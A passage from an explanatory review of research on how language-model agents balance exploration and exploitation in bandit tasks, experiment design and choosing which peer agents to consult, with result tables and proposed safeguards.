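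The best strategy is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be the special one. This often means pressing the same button several times, so variety isn't always a sign of good exploration. For each agent, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have been right given the evidence the agent collected. If the ideal reasoner did badly, the agent had collected poor evidence. Any gap between the agent's accuracy and the ideal reasoner's came from how the agent used that evidence.

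In eight models tested with less and more reasoning, longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor collection of evidence by only 3.0. Every model collected evidence less well than people did, though several used it as well or better. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of what it had seen, so its choices were too random for this task. For tasks with rewards, *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) similarly splits the missing reward into a part due to exploration and a part due to using what the agent found.

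Language models also seem to explore too little when they propose experiments in chemistry and biology. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models propose experiments in batches, with results taken from existing data. One task was to find the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions for a reaction. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but their proposals stayed close to combinations they had already tested. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the measures of exploration.

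A tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate closed about half the gap between the models and methods that seek out uncertain candidates. When Akke and colleagues kept the tool but removed the list of past results from the prompt, the models chose candidates about as uncertain as those chosen by Thompson sampling. They conclude that the models intend to explore but rely too heavily on examples in the prompt. Part of the change may be because a model without past results has little to follow except the tool. The wider search didn't clearly find better candidates.

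### Undervaluing information

A model could know that an option is uncertain and still not think it worth trying. The wording of the goal affects whether it explores. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, to maximise reward either "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" or "by finding out which arm" that was. The second wording led to better exploration. With it, GPT-4 did about as well as the bandit algorithms UCB and Thompson sampling when two success rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, but not when they differed by 20.

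When Sasso and colleagues hid a reward in a larger space, a five-by-five grid, the models often returned to squares they had already searched. Telling them to use their record of visited squares reduced the repeat visits but did not eliminate them. The task doesn't require random choices, since an agent could search the grid row by row.

The names of the options can also make a model stop exploring. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The table below shows regret as a share of the maximum possible when each option's reward was fixed, so one try of each was enough to find the best.

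| Model | Random labels | "Highest" on the worst option and "Lowest" on the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 79% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 29% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15% | 27% |

UCB, which ignores the labels, had a regret of 15%. Two of the three models therefore explored about as well as UCB when the names gave no hint, at least on this easy problem. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo lost most of the reward that a few tries would have secured. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored more when all the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. The models' choices seem to depend partly on whether a reward is positive or negative, not only on how it compares with the other options.

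These results don't fully separate undervaluing information from misjudging uncertainty. A model that keeps choosing "Highest" may think trying "Lowest" isn't worth one round, or it may be wrongly certain that "Lowest" is worse. To distinguish these, a tester could ask the model before each choice how likely the neglected option is to be better. If the model answers 40% with 1,000 rounds left and still never tries the option, it is undervaluing information. If it answers 1% after one unlucky result, it is misjudging uncertainty. If it correctly decides to try the option in 10% of rounds but never does, it is failing to carry out a random choice.

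### Training on bandit problems

Training can raise an agent's average reward while making it more likely to abandon the best option. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems with five options. They trained some agents by showing them UCB's calculations and others by rewarding choices that matched UCB's. They then tested each agent on 64 problems of 300 rounds.

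| Agent | Average reward | Best option chosen | Problems where it never chose the best option in the second half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 0.79 | 63% | 0 |
| Trained on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3 |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 16 |

The original model never abandoned the best option, but only because it kept choosing poor ones too. The difference between 3 and 6 problems could be chance. Even so, the reasoning of the agent rewarded for matching UCB gives a good reason to expect trouble in longer runs, because the agent had learned a slightly different formula:

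score = average + c × √(ln(n + 1) / n).

This bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried that option, so it does not grow while the agent does not try the option. With c = 0.5, the bonus for an option tried once stays at 0.42 until the agent tries it again. UCB's bonus for the same option keeps rising until UCB tries it again, reaching 0.99 after 50 rounds and 1.19 after 300.

Chen and colleagues attribute this greedy behavior to the reward. Late in a run, UCB usually chooses the option with the highest average, so an agent that always chooses that option earns most of the reward for matching UCB's choices. The problem would not be visible in an evaluation that reports only average reward.

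### Making whole actions vary

DORA Explorer is a method for making an agent explore without retraining it. Gurjar and colleagues designed it for tasks such as text adventures, where an action is a sentence. Raising the temperature may only reword the same action or make it unusable, so DORA varies which complete action the agent chooses.

1. The model decides whether to explore. If not, it takes its most likely action.
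2. If it explores, it writes a list of possible actions in one response.
3. Software removes any action that the agent has already tried in the same situation.
4. Software scores the remaining actions. The score is higher if the model finds the action's tokens likely on average, and lower if some are much less likely than others.
5. Software draws one action at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score).

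λ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If two actions score 1 and 0.5, they are equally likely to be chosen at λ = 0, while the first has a 73% chance at λ = 2 and a 99% chance at λ = 10. In text games the model sets λ itself. In the bandit tests, Gurjar and colleagues raised it from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule, so the agent chose at random at first and gradually became greedy.

| Method, over 500 rounds | Best option chosen | Regret |
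| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 68% | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B with DORA | 70% | 28.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 74% | 25.7 |
| UCB | 82% | 17.6 |

DORA did better than any fixed temperature, and in a set of cooking games it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31% to 46%. But DORA scores each action by how likely the model is to write it, not by how much the agent would learn from it. It adds random exploration and prevents some loops, but it doesn't correct a misjudgement about which option is most uncertain. When there are only a few options and a program can count the results, UCB is simpler and works better.

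Language models may be more useful for deciding which options to consider. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that models could suggest good candidates when there were very many options with meaningful descriptions. But all the models they tested were worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best option from past data. A developer could therefore have a model propose ten candidates and let a bandit algorithm decide which to test.

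### Agents that trust the wrong peer

Poor exploration becomes a safety problem when an agent relies on other agents to supply facts or check its work. Choi and colleagues gave ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B different passages of text, only two of which helped answer a given question. Which copies held the useful passages changed from question to question, so no single peer was always worth consulting. The agents still tended to ask the same peer, and they did worse than agents that picked a peer at random.

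In another group, GPT-5 worked on difficult science questions with three much smaller models and consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the best of the three, but GPT-5 hardly tested the other two, so it didn't have enough evidence to tell.

The same habit would be dangerous if a peer's reliability changed. Suppose an agent can send its code to either of two reviewers, and one finds a serious bug on the first day. If the agent then uses only that reviewer, it won't discover whether the other is better, and if an update makes its chosen reviewer worse, it will have no recent results from the other for comparison. Models had trouble with drifting rewards in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that they may adapt too slowly in such cases.

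The prompts in the peer experiments already asked agents to balance exploration with exploitation, so that instruction is weak protection. Choi and colleagues got better results when a program chose the peer, using a version of UCB that also accounted for how much the peers' answers differed. A simpler safeguard is to have an external randomiser send a fixed share of tasks to a peer other than the agent's favourite. Giving both peers the same tasks would make the comparison fairer, and using tasks whose answers the developer already knows would keep a bad answer from doing harm.
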